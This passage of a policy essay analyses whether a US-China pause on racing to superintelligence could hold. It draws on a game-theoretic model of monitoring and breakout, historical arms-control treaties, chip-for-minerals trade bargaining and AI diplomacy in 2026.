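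Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries would race. Monitoring can change that, because a country that discovers a breakout in time restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of timely discovery is q, a breakout is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. Complying is worth 2.5, so a q above about 32 percent is enough to deter cheating.

The amount of monitoring a pause requires depends on the response window, the time a country has to react. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so inspectors need to detect a breakout at a rate of about 3.2 percent a month. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, and monitoring at a monthly rate of m reduces that gain by 27m, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 5.6 percent a month.

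Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later makes faster progress. The time the follower would need to catch up falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and to 5.7 months after two. Once it drops below 6.9 months, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter a breakout outweighs the agreement's benefits. In the main example this happens at month 18.9, but the date changes under other assumptions.

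| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of every six | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. In Gan's analysis, the chance of a catastrophe during cooperation falls from 10 to 6.8 percent, which gives both countries less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring.

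The national payoffs and monitoring costs are invented, so these dates are not forecasts. The standard for deterrence is also lenient, because with a 32 percent chance of discovery, a breakout still succeeds 68 percent of the time. To cut that success rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause, the countries would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as they would pay for.

AI Futures Project's Plan A would be a much longer agreement. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers train models only in audited clusters and share their research openly.

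A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example, so Plan A would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or more shared safety research. Inspectors who already counted chips could also enforce a limit on new ones. In Gan's model, the follower's window shrinks only because its compute keeps growing, so a freeze on compute would stop the window from shrinking.

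### When a gap helps and when it doesn't

In Gan's game, a gap helps an agreement because the follower has to close it before benefiting from cheating. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring in the main example, though an agreement could at least begin if monitoring cost half as much.

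A compute lead can make up for a short lag. If the follower learns nothing from the leader's models, an agreement can start only if a follower with equal compute is at least 11.6 months behind. The minimum lag falls to 7.3 months for a follower with half the leader's compute and 4.9 months for one with a quarter. By the same formula, a follower with a sixteenth of the compute must be at least about 2.3 months behind. This supports keeping the chip controls, because selling China chips would make a breakout faster and an agreement harder to monitor.

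But this covers only cheating by the follower. Gan's main example assumes that if the leader cheats, the follower always has 12 months to respond, however many chips the leader has added. Gan also tries a version in which 12 months of secret progress at full speed gives the leader a decisive advantage. The follower's time to respond then shrinks as the leader's compute grows, and the agreement holds only until month 12.4. An agreement between two equal countries for which a 12-month lead is decisive holds until exactly the same date, so the gap no longer helps.

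A gap could even undermine an agreement. If a total lead of 12 months were decisive, a leader already six months ahead would need only about six more. That would give the follower less than the 6.9 months it needs to respond, so the agreement would fail at the start. A lead can therefore make an agreement easier for Washington to trust but harder for Beijing.

The game also assumes that a country that discovers cheating will restart its own programme. If a race is as dangerous as in Gan's main scenario, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting, and the follower could cheat without fear of a response. Safety research makes a restart worth the risk after about six months. In this scenario, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

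Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this danger is a large part of why arms control is so rare. A columnist in The New Indian Express notes that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors might therefore have to see a great deal inside AI laboratories. A leader has more valuable methods to hide, so a larger lead may make it less willing to let inspectors in.

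### Would China accept second place?

An agreement that stops both sides also preserves their ranking. In Gan's game, each country keeps the share of control it would have won in a race. If the leader's share rises from 50 to 55 percent, the follower gains less by cooperating, and the agreement's last month comes earlier, at month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. At 60 percent, it comes at month 2.9.

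The Soviet Union twice rejected American proposals that would have kept it behind. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States would have given up its atomic bombs only after an international system of control was in place. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) shows that Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb. In 1964, President Johnson proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers when the United States had far more of them, and the Soviet Union turned that down too.

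The first agreement to limit long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. Raymond Garthoff, who took part in the negotiations and later wrote *Détente and Confrontation*, stresses how much Soviet leaders valued American recognition of their equal status. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 land-based missile launchers to America's 1,054, but the United States was ahead in warheads and in missiles that could carry several of them. In *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), the historian John Maurer argues that the Nixon administration wanted to limit the number of missiles so that the competition would shift to technology, where America was stronger. Rough parity therefore helped, as did each side's belief that it was keeping an advantage.

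Countries that are behind have sometimes signed agreements before catching up. In 1963, when the United States had a large nuclear lead, the Soviet Union joined it in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests, partly because they were hard to detect from a distance, so the Soviet Union could keep developing weapons and catching up.

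Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a permanently smaller fleet, with three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each had. Sadao Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006) describes how Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, judged that Japan could not afford a race against American industry. The United States also promised not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam. Other Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty.

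The Japanese case is the best historical support for Anthropic's bargaining claim, because a country that was behind signed when it expected to do worse in a race. The Soviet Union refused in 1946 and 1964, when it still hoped to catch up. China's answer may therefore depend on whether it expects to catch up in chips. Bessent thinks its chipmakers are probably many years behind, but Beijing is spending heavily on the assumption that they can catch up. If Beijing believes they can, it has good reason to delay any freeze until they have.

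### Minerals for tariffs and chips

China also has leverage over the United States, as the trade war of 2025 showed. After Trump raised tariffs, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for precision-guided missiles, drones and many other products. Under a truce later that year, the United States lowered its tariffs and China lifted those controls, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese leader Xi's US visit delivers few breakthroughs* (2026) recounts.

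Technology controls were part of that bargaining. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 again was part of the deal on rare-earth magnets, and Bessent said Washington had used the chip as a bargaining counter in the talks. That autumn, Washington suspended its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, which NDTV also attributes to Xi's control of rare earths.

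Washington therefore got something for relaxing its controls, though tariffs fell in the same period and the effects are hard to separate. The H20 may have contributed little, because Beijing soon discouraged companies from buying it. Most of what Washington got was also the return of supplies that China had cut off during the dispute. In *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026), Geo News judged that the balance of power had shifted towards Xi.

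Both countries are now trying to eliminate the other's leverage. China is building its own chips. Jared Mondschein, of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, told Hürriyet Daily News that Trump wanted stable relations until the United States could reduce its vulnerabilities. This resembles Fearon's problem, because a country that expects its leverage to weaken has a reason to use it early.

### What the leaders agreed about AI

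American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when the lag of Chinese models was at its peak of 14 months. They reached no agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries agreed on more in 2026, when the lag was about half as long. One would not expect this pattern if a large lead made China more willing to negotiate. But dangerous incidents had also become more common by 2026, so the smaller gap may have had little to do with the further agreement.

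When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also extended the trade truce by two months, to January 10, 2027. Trump ruled out slowing down. He said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," and claimed a US lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", which is longer than most analysts estimate.

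Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in the lead gave him "more leeway" to approve the talks, but considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). That confidence may make it easier to agree on a hotline, which reveals little, but harder to agree on a pause, which would require inspectors. Even the hotline needs more work. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer the calls on each side.

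On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Washington announced its limits on remote access to chips. China's Commerce Ministry complained that the limits departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The meeting still went ahead, and Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xi also called for coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

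A week after the new limits, China extended its suspension of export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony until January 27, 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said China was being patient but still had "many options" (Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*). By early December, the tighter controls had not ended the truce or the talks, but the rule had only begun to affect Chinese companies.

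### Proposals that go further

When Amodei called for a slowdown that would eventually include China, Chinese officials and state media reacted mainly to the chip controls in the same essay. Global Times, as quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto, described the plan as an attempt to restrain China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The Chinese government may have objected to the terms more than to the idea of limits, since Xi has repeatedly said that AI should stay under human control.

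The New Indian Express column suggests a different inducement, evidence of danger. Drawing on Roussel and colleagues' model, it argues that a follower stops racing when it takes the danger more seriously, and that cutting its chip supply does not have this effect. It criticizes Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Washington can share some evidence of danger without giving up much of its lead, though details of how an AI system broke into computers could also help attackers.

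On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Britain would pursue during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. China might find such terms easier to accept than a pause, because they would not keep it behind the United States.

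The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary pledge by six American companies, not an international agreement, although Trump signed it five days after he hosted Xi for a state dinner. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open whether its safeguards should later become law (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much by speeding up. The accord's auditors might develop methods that international inspectors could use, but the accord gives China no way to check what American companies are doing. At the signing, Trump said there would be "a winner and a loser" in super intelligence, which is unlikely to encourage the country that is behind to join an agreement.

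### Did the chip controls help?

Washington has eased technology controls in exchange for minerals, but the AI measures that the two governments announced in 2026 include no exchange of chips for limits on AI. The controls did not prevent those measures, and there is little sign that the controls led to them. Both governments had their own reasons to want a hotline, and a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is easy to make when nobody can check whether it is kept.

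Washington could use the rule on remote access to try the bargain on a small scale. It could license some rentals in Johor in return for inspections of what the tenants train, and withdraw the licences if a tenant cheated. Trump and Xi could discuss such an exchange when they meet in Miami in mid-December.
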